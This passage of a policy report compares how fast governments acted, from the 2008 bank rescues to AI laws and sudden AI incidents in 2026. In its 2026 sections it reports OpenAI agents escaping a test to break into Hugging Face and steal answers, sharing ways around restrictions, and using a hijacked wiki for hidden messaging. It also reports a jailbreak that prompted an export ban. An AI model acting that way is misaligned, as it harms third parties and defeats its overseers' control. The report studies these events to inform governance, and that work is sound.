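Another reason for caution is that central banks and legislatures decide different kinds of questions, which explains some of the difference in speed. Legislatures tend to delegate narrow tasks and keep the choices that divide people. A central bank that lends against good collateral expects to get its money back, while Congress in 2008 was deciding how much public money to put at risk and for whose benefit.

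### Mistakes made at speed

The Fed let Lehman fail, which spread panic around the world, and rescued AIG the next day. Fed officials later said that they had no legal power to lend to Lehman because it lacked enough good collateral. The economist Laurence Ball reviewed the evidence from official investigations and concluded in *The Fed and Lehman Brothers* (2018) that Lehman did have enough collateral. If he is right, a few officials had the power to rescue Lehman but misjudged over one weekend how much damage its bankruptcy would do.

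The AIG loan needed correcting almost immediately. On October 8, the Federal Reserve (2008) authorized another $37.8 billion, and by October 29 AIG owed $89.6 billion. Its first loans carried 14% interest, and the government took the right to 79.9% of its shares. Harsh terms discourage other companies from seeking a rescue, but they also weaken a company already short of cash, and officials softened AIG's terms that November. Taxpayers eventually made a profit. The banks that had bought protection from AIG were paid in full, which critics saw as a second, indirect bailout.

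European officials also built crisis tools in a hurry. In October 2011, leaders ordered two new vehicles to stretch the rescue fund's money up to fivefold. The fund's staff designed them within weeks, then found that doubling or tripling the money was more realistic. Officials later closed both vehicles without using them.

The most lasting risk is moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when others will bear the losses. The Fed had helped rescue another investment bank, Bear Stearns, in March 2008, and Lehman's creditors may have expected the same. Since 2023, large depositors have had less reason to check whether their bank is sound. A slower decision wouldn't remove this problem, because Congress's bailout also created it.

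In the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, Congress limited the Fed's emergency lending to programs open to many borrowers, barred emergency loans to insolvent companies, and required the Treasury secretary to approve each program in advance. It also let the FDIC use its emergency exception only for banks that have already failed. The Fed could no longer lend to a single company to rescue it, as it did with AIG, although Congress gave the FDIC a separate power to wind up large financial companies.

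These limits added another party with a veto, but the system could still act quickly. The 2023 loan program followed the new rules and was set up in one weekend. GAO must also review every use of the FDIC's exception and report to Congress, so officials can act before they have to explain their decisions.

### What AI regulators have

AI regulators have some of the powers that bank regulators had in 2023 and much less of everything else.

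| Condition | Bank regulators in March 2023 | AI regulators in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Standing power | An emergency exception in force since 1991 | The AI Act lets the European Commission order a company to withdraw a general-purpose model; Congress has passed no comparable law |
| Tool | Deposit guarantees and loans | Orders to restrict a model, which can't recall weights that anyone has already copied |
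| Data | Live deposit figures from supervised banks | Mostly tests that companies run themselves, plus incident reports |
| Staff | Examiners in frequent contact with banks | Small teams and, in the United States, a very small budget |

The outside evaluators Anthropic has agreed to admit would improve the data most. But examiners were also watching SVB, so a law would also have to specify what happens when a company does not respond to a warning.

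The difference in tools is harder to overcome. People run on a bank partly because they expect others to run, so a believable promise can stop them. The ECB calmed investors this way without buying anything. A promise to act doesn't make a dangerous AI model safer. A regulator has to find the model, restrict it and repair the damage. So an AI regulator that acted as fast as central banks would still gain less from its speed than they did.

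The financial cases help lawmakers more with the question of who pays. In 2023, nobody fought over who would pay because the 1991 law had already assigned the cost to the banks. A legislature could decide now whether AI developers, their insurers or taxpayers will pay for testing models and for repairing hospital networks after an attack. The war-of-attrition model suggests another reason to decide early. In that model, waiting hurts both sides, but an AI company that would rather have no rule loses nothing by holding out.

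## How long AI rules have taken under consensus, federal and central government

In April 2023, China's internet regulator published draft rules for generative AI, which produces text, images or sound. The rules took effect four months later. The EU's AI Act took 40 months from proposal to entry into force. This gap is weaker evidence than it seems that centralized governments handle AI faster, because the Chinese rules have 24 articles about one kind of service, while the AI Act has 113 articles about a huge range of uses.

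The table shows the main steps for the most important AI rules so far. After each date is the number of months since the first step.

| Rule | First step | Adopted | In force | First binding duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, generative AI measures | April 2023 | July 2023 (3) | August 2023 (4) | August 2023 (4) |
| China, labels on AI content | September 2024 | March 2025 (6) | September 2025 (12) | September 2025 (12) |
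| Japan, AI Promotion Act | February 2025 | May 2025 (3) | June 2025 (4) | None with a penalty |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | May 2024 | December 2024 (7) | January 2026 (20) | January 2026 (20), fines suspended for at least a year |
| California, SB 53 | January 2025 | September 2025 (8) | January 2026 (12) | January 2026 (12) |
| New York, RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025 (9) | January 2027 (22) | January 2027 (22) |
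| Illinois, SB 315 | 2025–2026 session | July 2026 (18 at most) | January 2027 (24 at most) | January 2027 (24 at most) |
| EU, AI Act | April 2021 | June 2024 (38) | August 2024 (40) | February 2025 (46) |
| US Congress, FRONTIER Act | June 2026 (draft) | Pending | – | – |
| United Kingdom, bill on the most powerful models | July 2024 (promise) | No bill after 29 months | – | – |
| United Nations, scientific panel and dialogue | October 2023 (advisory body) | August 2025 (22) | July 2026, first dialogue (33) | None |

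The starting dates aren't quite comparable. Chinese ministries draft rules in private before they publish anything, whereas the European Commission asked for public comments on a white paper 14 months before it proposed the Act. California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. Counting from when that bill was introduced, California took 23 months rather than 12 to bring a law into force.

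ChatGPT's release in November 2022 is a fairer starting point, because every government learned of it at the same time. Duties on the companies behind such models began 9 months later in China, 33 months later in the EU, 38 in California and South Korea, and 50 in New York and Illinois. The EU had the slowest procedure of any that produced a law, yet its duties began five months before California's. It had started work 19 months before ChatGPT's release, so it could add the new models to a bill it was already negotiating.

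That lead had limited practical effect, because for the first year the Commission couldn't investigate or fine a company that broke the rules for general-purpose models. According to the Commission's guidance, these powers began in August 2026, seven months after California's law took effect.

### Where the AI Act's 38 months went

Most of the 38 months passed before the European Parliament and the member governments began bargaining. The governments took 20 months to settle a common position, and the Parliament took 26. Its committees argued over which of them should lead, and its members then filed more than 3,000 amendments. The bargaining took six months. Legal checks, translation and formal votes took another six.

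The Commission's proposal regulated AI mainly by what people use it for. It banned a few uses, such as some kinds of social scoring, and put heavy duties on "high-risk" ones, such as software that sorts job applicants. The model behind ChatGPT has no single use, so it didn't fit this scheme well. ChatGPT came out a week before the member governments settled their position, and the Parliament later added duties for the models themselves.

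In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy objected to binding rules for general-purpose AI models and asked for voluntary codes instead. The three countries have almost half of the EU's population and needed only one more government to block the AI Act. After three days of talks in December, negotiators agreed on light duties for most general-purpose models and heavier ones for models that pose systemic risk.

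If the EU had passed the AI Act in 18 months, the law would have had no specific rules for general-purpose models, and the EU would have had to start again just as ChatGPT was spreading. The slow procedure therefore produced a better law, but only because the technology happened to change while the bill was still open. OpenAI's o1 came out too late to affect the Act.

The Act's high-risk duties are broad, and companies need detailed technical standards to know how to meet them. European standards bodies fell behind schedule in writing these standards, a delay that a faster Parliament would not have fixed. In 2026, EU legislators postponed the main high-risk duties from August 2026 to December 2027 so that the standards and other support could be ready (explanation reprinted in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*). The law firm Lewis Silkin calls this the most consequential change in the package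 (*The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). The implementation lag for those duties will be 42 months, longer than the 38 months that legislators took to pass the Act.

### Is centralized China faster?

China regulates AI mostly through narrow rules that its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, issues with other ministries, without a vote by the national legislature. The first covered algorithms that recommend content and took effect in March 2022. Rules on deepfakes followed in January 2023, then the generative AI measures and the labeling rules. Each took effect 4 to 12 months after its public draft.

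The generative AI measures were the quickest partly because the regulator could reuse existing systems. The rules on recommendation algorithms had set up a public register, and companies whose services could influence public opinion already had to pass a security assessment. The 2023 measures extended both to chatbots and image generators.

Three months still left time for objections and for correcting at least one serious mistake in a short rule. The April draft would have required all model output to be true and accurate, which no developer could guarantee. The July version called for effective measures to improve accuracy, and exempted companies that don't offer their models to the public.

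Mark and Morison (2025) argue in *Governing AI Decision-Making* that China began by regulating content because each government regulates AI according to the problem it sees. The United States worries about falling behind in innovation, the EU about a lack of public trust, and China about a threat to stability. A Chinese technical standard from 2024 shows how specific content rules can be. Companies must test their models on sample questions, and a model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it shouldn't. Most of the worst content on the standard's list is political.

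China has no general AI law, which would be its equivalent of the AI Act. The State Council, China's cabinet, included such a law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but dropped it from the 2025 plan. The European equivalent of a Chinese ministry rule is a regulator using its existing powers, which can also be quick. Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data at the end of March 2023, 11 days before China published its draft. ChatGPT went offline in Italy and returned in late April, after OpenAI had made changes.

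Speed varies widely among other centralized governments. Japan's parliament passed its AI law in three months, but the law carries no penalties. It calls for companies to cooperate with the government, which can investigate problems and give advice. Legislators probably agreed quickly because the law required so little.

South Korea's National Assembly merged 19 bills and passed its AI Basic Act in December 2024, 12 days after it impeached the president. Earlier bills, dating back to 2020, had lapsed when the previous Assembly's term ended in May 2024. The seven months in the table therefore cover only the last part of a process that took more than four years. The Act then gave companies a year to prepare, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least a year after that.

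Britain is the clearest counterexample. In July 2024 its government, which had a majority of more than 150 seats in the House of Commons, promised to put requirements on the companies developing the most powerful models. No domestic veto player stood in the way, but The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed the bill to stay in line with the Trump administration. Ministers then considered a broader bill that would also deal with copyright.

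Britain acted fast where it needed no new law. In April 2023, it announced a task force on advanced AI, which became the AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) that November. The institute has more than 100 technical staff and tests models before their release, but it depends on companies agreeing to take part.

China is therefore faster at narrow rules that a ministry can issue under existing powers. There is no sign in the record that centralized governments pass broad laws faster, or that they start sooner when their leaders don't want to.

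### Did federal division slow the United States?

American states passed three laws on frontier AI while Congress passed none. The first was California's SB 53, which followed a failed bill, SB 1047. That bill would have required developers to test for catastrophic risks and build in a way to shut models down, and it would have made them liable if they failed to take reasonable care and their models caused a disaster. When Governor Newsom vetoed it, he asked a group of experts for advice, and they recommended more transparency. He signed SB 53, which mostly requires disclosure, exactly a year after the veto. California succeeded quickly the second time partly because the new bill required less of developers.

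New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul signed it only in December, after negotiating amendments that brought it closer to California's law. Illinois's law is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). States copied each other, which saved time and kept their laws more alike than critics of a state "patchwork" feared.

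In Congress, the plan with the broadest support was the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June 2026 (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). In July, they introduced its safety provisions as the FRONTIER Act, which would require large developers to publish risk plans, report incidents and undergo independent audits. It would also replace a patchwork of state rules with one national standard, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).

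Eleven AI bills had cleared committee by September 17, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that month that House Speaker Mike Johnson thought companies could regulate themselves and that President Trump opposed new restrictions. It also reported that Senate Majority Leader John Thune was working on a bill with Democrat Amy Klobuchar but didn't know whether it would gain support, and that his deputy, John Barrasso, saw no solution ready for a vote.

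All of these leaders work in Washington, and the states have no vote in Congress, so federalism can't be the main reason for the deadlock. It did add one serious dispute.

#### The fight over pre-emption

Pre-emption means that a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. AI companies want it because one rule is easier to follow than 50. In 2025, the House voted to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years, but the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1.

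The June 2026 draft was narrower. It would have overridden, for three years, state laws "specifically regulating the development of" AI models, meaning what a developer does before deployment. The law firm DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concludes that rules on chatbots in use would have survived, but that the three state frontier laws might not have. Yet the draft borrowed many of its safety provisions from those laws, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

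A strictness scale from 0 to 10 shows why pre-emption is so hard to settle. Suppose there is no federal rule, so most states are at 0, but a few have reached 3. Congress considers a federal rule at 2.

| Member of Congress | Federal rule at 2 that overrides the states | Federal rule at 2 as a minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Favors 6 | Objects, because the strict states fall from 3 to 2 | Accepts, because other states rise from 0 to 2 |
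| Favors 1 | Accepts, because the strict states fall from 3 to 2 | Gains nothing, because 2 is as far from 1 as 0 is |

Before any state acted, the member who favors 6 would have accepted the rule in either form. Early state laws therefore protected people sooner but made a weak national law harder to pass. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the committee handling the issue, takes nearly this position. She opposes overriding state laws if the federal standard is too weak.

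By December, the bargaining had shifted toward the states. Three serious bills were under consideration, and none would override stronger state laws (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models.

| Bill | Who tests the models | Distinctive feature |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as Trahan revised it | Independent bodies | No binding federal safety standards |
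| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Independent bodies | A developer needs approval before releasing a model |
| SAFE AI Act (Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Officials could limit how fast a company's models improve |

Trahan's new version drops pre-emption, which may be why Obernolte isn't a formal sponsor, although the two are still talking. Of the three bills, only the SAFE AI Act has sponsors from both parties. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the federal rules as "a floor – not a ceiling". The bill's Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy of Utah, also wants states to be free to set their own safeguards.

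Unfinished bills also lapse when this Congress ends in early January, as South Korea's did in 2024, and their sponsors must reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both chambers, but Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, points out that the president could still veto a bill, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. Londono writes for the Cato Institute, a think tank that favors light regulation, and sees the veto as a chance to pass a modest law.

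Even if the SAFE AI Act passed quickly, most of its duties would start 18 months later, although the commerce secretary could order an emergency halt almost at once. If AI's time horizon doubled every four months, it would grow about 23-fold in those 18 months. Some of this delay is unavoidable, because the government's small AI testing center would first have to hire evaluators and write standards.

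Congress can move quickly when its members agree. The Take It Down Act bans the publication of intimate images without consent, including AI deepfakes. Its sponsors reintroduced it in January 2025, the House passed it by 409 votes to 2, and Trump signed it that May. A related bill, which would let victims sue the people who make such deepfakes, passed the Senate in January 2026 but had gone no further by August, according to Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026).

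Federal division slowed national legislation somewhat, but it also kept the public from depending entirely on Washington. Britain has no equivalent of California that could pass its own AI safety law while ministers hesitate. Because so many developers are in California, its laws reach much of the industry. But state laws are less secure than national ones. The Trump administration has pushed back against them since an executive order in December 2025, as Parekh notes, and a later Congress could still override them.

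### The United Nations

The UN took 33 months to go from setting up an AI advisory body to holding the first meeting of its Global Dialogue on AI Governance. *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes the steps. Secretary-General António Guterres set up the advisory body in 2023. In 2024, all 193 member states adopted a Global Digital Compact that committed them to cooperate more on AI. In August 2025, the General Assembly created the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue. The dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026, with delegations from 163 countries.

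None of this binds any company or government. Tony Oweke, a former Kenyan adviser who helped secure the two new bodies, told Stokel-Walker that the next scheduled chance to strengthen them is a review in 2027 or 2028. Member states can propose a resolution at any time, and the General Assembly can pass it by majority vote. But a resolution without the support of the United States and China, where the most capable models come from, would change little. So changing the UN's voting rules wouldn't remove the main obstacle.

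The UN may be more useful for shortening recognition lag than for making rules. Friederike Schüür of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, suggests that the UN should help countries detect AI incidents and share information about them, so that each doesn't have to build its own monitoring system. Such an agreement would require much less of governments than a limit on AI development, though a country that hosts AI companies might still prefer to keep incidents quiet.

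### What the rules cover

The laws also differ in which companies they cover and what officials can do to a company that breaks them.

| Rule | Who must comply | Main duties | Penalties and powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, generative AI measures | Companies offering generative AI to the public in China | Keep out illegal content; some must pass a security assessment and register | Warnings, orders to fix or suspend a service |
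| EU, AI Act rules for general-purpose models | Developers of such models, with extra duties for the most advanced | Document the model; assess and reduce systemic risks | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover; orders to withdraw a model |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers, with most duties on those with revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety plan; report critical incidents within 15 days | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
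| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety plan; report critical incidents within 72 hours | Fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Companies offering generative AI or AI for sensitive uses, plus the largest models | Tell users that they are dealing with AI; manage risks | Fines of up to 30 million won, about $20,000 |

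The AI Act also covers software used to decide who gets a job or a loan, bans some uses of AI and requires labels on deepfakes. A fast legislature would need many votes to pass similar rules one at a time. The EU doesn't look especially slow when measured by how much law it produced per month.

A broad law can still miss the newest danger. The AI Act largely exempts research and testing before a model reaches the European market. When OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, the case fell into a gray area, according to a New York Times report that Parekh summarizes. China's 2023 measures exempt models that a company doesn't offer to the public. California's much shorter law, SB 53, requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, so on this point the quick, narrow law covers more. But California can only fine a developer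 under SB 53, whereas the Commission can order a model off the European market.

A company with $20 billion in annual revenue could be fined up to $600 million in the EU, but only up to $1 million for a single violation in California. The California law relies more on publicity than on fines.

### Staff and enforcement so far

The Commission's AI Office enforces the rules for general-purpose models. In July it had 145 staff, including 34 in its compliance team and 38 in its safety team, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). The Commission has asked for 38 more, but they depend on the EU's 2027 budget. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the think tank Pour Demain recommends at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models alone by 2030. That is more than the whole Office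 had in July.

National authorities enforce the rules for most other AI systems. In August, the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) said that effective enforcement would depend on member states naming those authorities and giving them enough resources. The EU needed only a weighted majority of governments to pass the Act, but any one government can weaken enforcement in its own country by neglecting its authority.

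The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, three weeks after its powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euronews published *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) in October. In late November, about four months after the Hugging Face attack, the Commission was still gathering information. It was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had experienced, which ones affected the EU, and what they had changed since, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

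That isn't slow for an investigation, but the AI Office depends heavily on what companies tell it. In an open letter summarized by Uuk, civil society groups complain that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results itself, and to use all of its powers, up to fines and removal from the market, if answers are inadequate.

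Foreign pressure may discourage enforcement. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law in July, Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price". The United States has no vote on EU decisions, but it can make the EU hesitate to enforce its rules, much as it made British ministers hesitate over their bill. Governments that consider only domestic veto players will underestimate how long it takes to regulate American companies.

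China has enforced its rules against many more products, though mostly for different reasons. By March 2025, the Cyberspace Administration had registered 346 generative AI services. In June it said it had acted against more than 3,500 AI products and removed 960,000 pieces of content in the first stage of a campaign against misuse. These figures show that a central regulator with established powers can act on a large scale within months. But the campaign mainly targeted unregistered services, fake images and illegal content, so it provides little evidence about whether the regulator could handle a model that escaped its developer's control.

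In the United States, enforcement has barely begun. New York has opened registration for large developers, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and has given the work to a new office in its financial regulator. New York therefore has an AI regulator experienced in supervising large companies, which neither Congress nor most other states can yet offer.

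## How governments responded to sudden AI risks in 2026

Laws are slow to pass, and in 2026 several AI dangers appeared too suddenly for governments to respond with new ones. Their responses took from three days to several months. Companies published precise dates for some of these episodes, but the US government kept much of its own work secret.

### A model too good at hacking

In April, Anthropic held Claude Mythos Preview back from general release because it was so good at hacking, and gave it first to selected organizations so they could fix their own software. Epoch AI, a research group, concluded in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that the model's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend, though its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. A government planning from the trend would have expected a model this good at exploiting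 flaws around November.

Governments learned of the danger almost at once because Anthropic announced it. Anthropic also decided on the restriction that protected the public, without an order from any government.

On the day of Anthropic's warning, U.S. Representatives Trahan and Obernolte drafted a bill to require safety testing, according to New York Times reporting that Parekh summarizes. Five months later, the bill had stalled. President Trump started later but finished sooner, signing an executive order on June 2.

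The EU already had a law with rules for such models, but the European Commission couldn't enforce them until August 2. A spokesperson promised that the Commission would secure access to Mythos after that date if needed, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. OpenAI gave the Commission access to a new model. Anthropic declined a meeting about Mythos with members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. In late July, the Commission's AI Office was still struggling to get access to some frontier models, including Mythos, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*. Because of this implementation lag, the EU waited more than three months for enforcement powers whose start date its legislators had set in 2024.

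### The June order and the export ban

Trump's order told national security agencies to build a classified test of AI models' hacking ability. The agencies would then design a framework for developers to voluntarily submit unreleased models for review, as Reddy explains in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*. The government could have access to the models for up to 30 days before release. Trump had declined to sign an earlier version that allowed 90 days.

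Under section 3(c), nothing in the order authorizes "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* points out that the same section sets up a way to measure when a model has become dangerous, which is what a mandatory system would need most. Ten days later, the administration restricted two models without such a measure.

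Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use on June 9, alongside the more restricted Claude Mythos 5. On June 12, the US government suspended access to both for all foreign nationals. Amazon's report of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, apparently prompted the suspension, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*.

The Commerce Department used export-control law, which limits the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026) reported that the ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic said that to comply, it had to switch the models off for every customer.

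The government issued a binding order three days after a model's release, but the tool it used didn't fit the problem. The department began to ease the ban two weeks later, on June 26, when it let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to a small group of approved organizations, according to Stratfor, a geopolitical analysis firm. It lifted the ban on June 30, after 18 days, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day.

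Anthropic brought Fable 5 back with one added filter, which blocked a single technique for finding software flaws, according to Tom's Hardware. An official with a power designed for AI could perhaps have ordered that filter without affecting most customers. During the 18 days, a Chinese model, GLM-5.2, held the top benchmark positions among available models.

Also on June 26, OpenAI confirmed that, at the administration's request, it would at first release GPT-5.6 only to organizations the government had vetted. It said such a process shouldn't become the long-term default. The order didn't give the government power to require this, but OpenAI had just seen a rival lose two products and had good reason to agree. *The Many Open Questions...* (Lawfare, October 2026) treats the result as a licensing system in practice, although Congress never passed one.

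The framework took another two months. The administration reportedly finished it in early August but didn't publish it, according to Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reported that companies saw the final text at a meeting where they couldn't photograph it. Developers who want to follow it have to rely largely on memory.

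### The attack on Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could solve difficult security problems. Some of its agents escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers. Most of the early dates come from *What the latest disclosure means for organizations deploying AI agents*, by the American law firm Lowenstein Sandler. The table counts days from the start of the break-in.

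| Day | Date | Event |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | About July 9 | The agents escape the test environment |
| 0 to 2 | July 11–13 | They break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 5 | July 16 | Hugging Face announces that an autonomous AI agent attacked it |
| 7 | Weekend of July 18 | OpenAI's staff find evidence in their own logs |
| 9 | July 20 | OpenAI tells Hugging Face, which has already gone to the FBI |
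| 10 | July 21 | OpenAI tells the public |
| 12 | July 23 | The White House confirms that it is monitoring the matter; members of Congress introduce two bills |
| 22 | August 2 | The European Commission's enforcement powers begin |
| 44 | August 24 | The Commission's AI Office sends its first formal requests for information to AI companies |

The FBI knew about the intrusion before day 10 but did not know that a company's own test had caused it. On July 23, a White House official told Reuters that Trump's technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, had received a briefing (Rozen, 2026, *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue*). The National (2026) couldn't establish whether anyone had notified the federal agencies responsible for cybersecurity. European officials found out when the public did, and Brando Benifei, who leads the European Parliament's work on AI, complained that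 "we learned of it from a corporate blog".

By day 10 the attack had been over for eight days, so even the fastest emergency procedure started then could not have stopped it. The useful rules would have been ones already in force on how companies contain and monitor models under test.

OpenAI had also missed earlier signs. Küsters' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* reports that the company's agents had been sharing ways around their restrictions for about two months when an unrelated outage exposed them. OpenAI closed the gaps, but a model that was still running restored the arrangement within two days. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company later admitted some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

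After Hugging Face was attacked, safeguards against misuse slowed its response. The company tried to analyze records of the attack with two Anthropic models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the records contained real attack commands. Hugging Face then used GLM-5.2, which had no such restriction.

The two bills appeared only two days after OpenAI's announcement, partly because Trahan and Obernolte had been working on theirs since April. Neither had become law by December. OpenAI paused some of its work and delayed its next model, Astra, though no American authority publicly ordered it to do either. It had released Astra by early September.

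### Nobody had to report it

Both companies disclosed the attack voluntarily. AI policy researcher Helen Toner warned that no existing policy on frontier AI would have required anyone to tell even a government (Fortune, 2026). California's SB 53 didn't require a report either. A state emergency official told a hearing on August 10 that the attack "did not meet the threshold," according to Mission Local. OpenAI, which had once fought the law, then asked the state to toughen it (The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*).

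Küsters explains that the EU AI Act barely applied. The agents broke out during an internal test, which falls under the Act's exemption for work before release (Article 2(8)), and the duty to report serious incidents (Article 55(1)(c)) covers only developers of models already on the market. Companies run their most demanding tests before release, so dangerous abilities are most likely to appear first while the exemption applies.

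The exemption may not cover the whole incident. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) notes that one of the two models involved was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released. The Commission could argue that the Act's duties applied to that model, although OpenAI says the unreleased one was mainly responsible.

A reporting duty wouldn't have helped much in July. OpenAI went public about three days after it found the evidence, well within California's 15-day limit. For most of the ten days, it hadn't noticed what its agents were doing. Such a duty would matter more when a company knows about a problem and doesn't disclose it.

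In the spring, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it for two months to pass messages to one another. Outside researchers found it, and OpenAI confirmed it on September 5, weeks after its leaders learned of it. The company has since filed a report with the European Commission, which wouldn't say when it received the report, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The EU's code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, gives companies five days to report a cybersecurity breach and 15 to report serious harm. If a model misbehaves without causing measurable harm, it isn't clear that either deadline applies.

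In UVA Darden's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (2026), Laseter warns that badly designed rules could discourage companies from reporting incidents voluntarily and leave governments knowing less. Aviation may offer a solution. Küsters notes that its independent accident investigators cover test flights as well as ordinary ones. The White House had a chance to close the gap in incident reporting two weeks after OpenAI's announcement, but its final framework contained no process for public reporting.

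### The September accord and the hotline

In September, the White House issued its Accord on Super Intelligence, which encourages companies to admit embedded evaluators like those Amodei had proposed. The accord came six to ten weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, which is quick for an industry-wide agreement, but it is only "morally binding" and relies on persuasion.

Evaluators of this kind could shorten the slowest part of the July episode. Someone outside OpenAI's management with access to its logs might have raised the alarm in the spring. But the evaluators would need somebody to report to, and the accord gives no regulator the power to act on their findings.

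During the Chinese president's state visit the same month, the White House also announced the steps toward a hotline that Amodei welcomed. The president could take those steps without Congress but needed Beijing's consent. A hotline lets one government tell the other what it knows, so its speed would depend on how soon each government learns what its own companies have done. If OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese company in July, Beijing might have concluded that the United States had attacked it, and American officials couldn't have explained otherwise for ten days because they didn't know what had happened either.

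### The cryptography warnings

Encryption protects bank transactions, private messages and government secrets by relying on mathematical problems that are too hard to solve in practice. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each discovered flaws in some of that mathematics while testing unreleased models. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the companies haven't broken the encryption in everyday use but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power.

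Since the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic, and to a lesser extent Google, had been privately warning the government's AI testing center and the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and helps protect American secrets. The government then asked the labs to pause their cryptography research. The NSA also wanted any further work confined to a small team that coordinated closely with it, according to a New York Times report summarized in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). The agency has since disputed these reports (Barrett, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, 2026).

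The request had no legal force. VandeHei couldn't establish whether every lab complied, and Anthropic and OpenAI announced no pause in their statement of December 5. The companies cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and argued that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. Intelligence officials feared that China would steal the labs' results. A pause would leave less to steal, but it would also delay defenders in learning which systems to replace.

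On December 2, the NSA and two other agencies warned the public that AI companies had made discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", though they saw no immediate and widespread threat. According to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), the NSA also urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption, which uses different mathematics and should withstand future quantum computers.

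The government's encryption warning came sooner than the labs had expected and caused confusion. Anthropic had just published research on weaknesses in lattice cryptography, which some of the new standards use, and readers couldn't tell whether the warning referred to that work. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, quoted specialists who saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. Three days after the warning, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI explained that the weaknesses behind it were unrelated to the lattice research and didn't affect the new standards.

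Most of the delay still lies ahead. A June executive order gave federal agencies until 2030 to protect the keys of their most important systems, until 2031 to replace those systems' digital signatures, and until 2035 to finish everything else. If the NSA had warned the public as soon as the labs came forward, agencies would have gained at most about six months on that schedule. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to convert their systems by mid-2027, several years earlier than they had intended, which suggests that some organizations can move much faster than the federal deadlines.

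Delaying an encryption upgrade puts data at risk even if nobody breaks the old encryption for years. The NSA says that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later, and no upgrade can protect messages they have already copied.

### Where the speed came from

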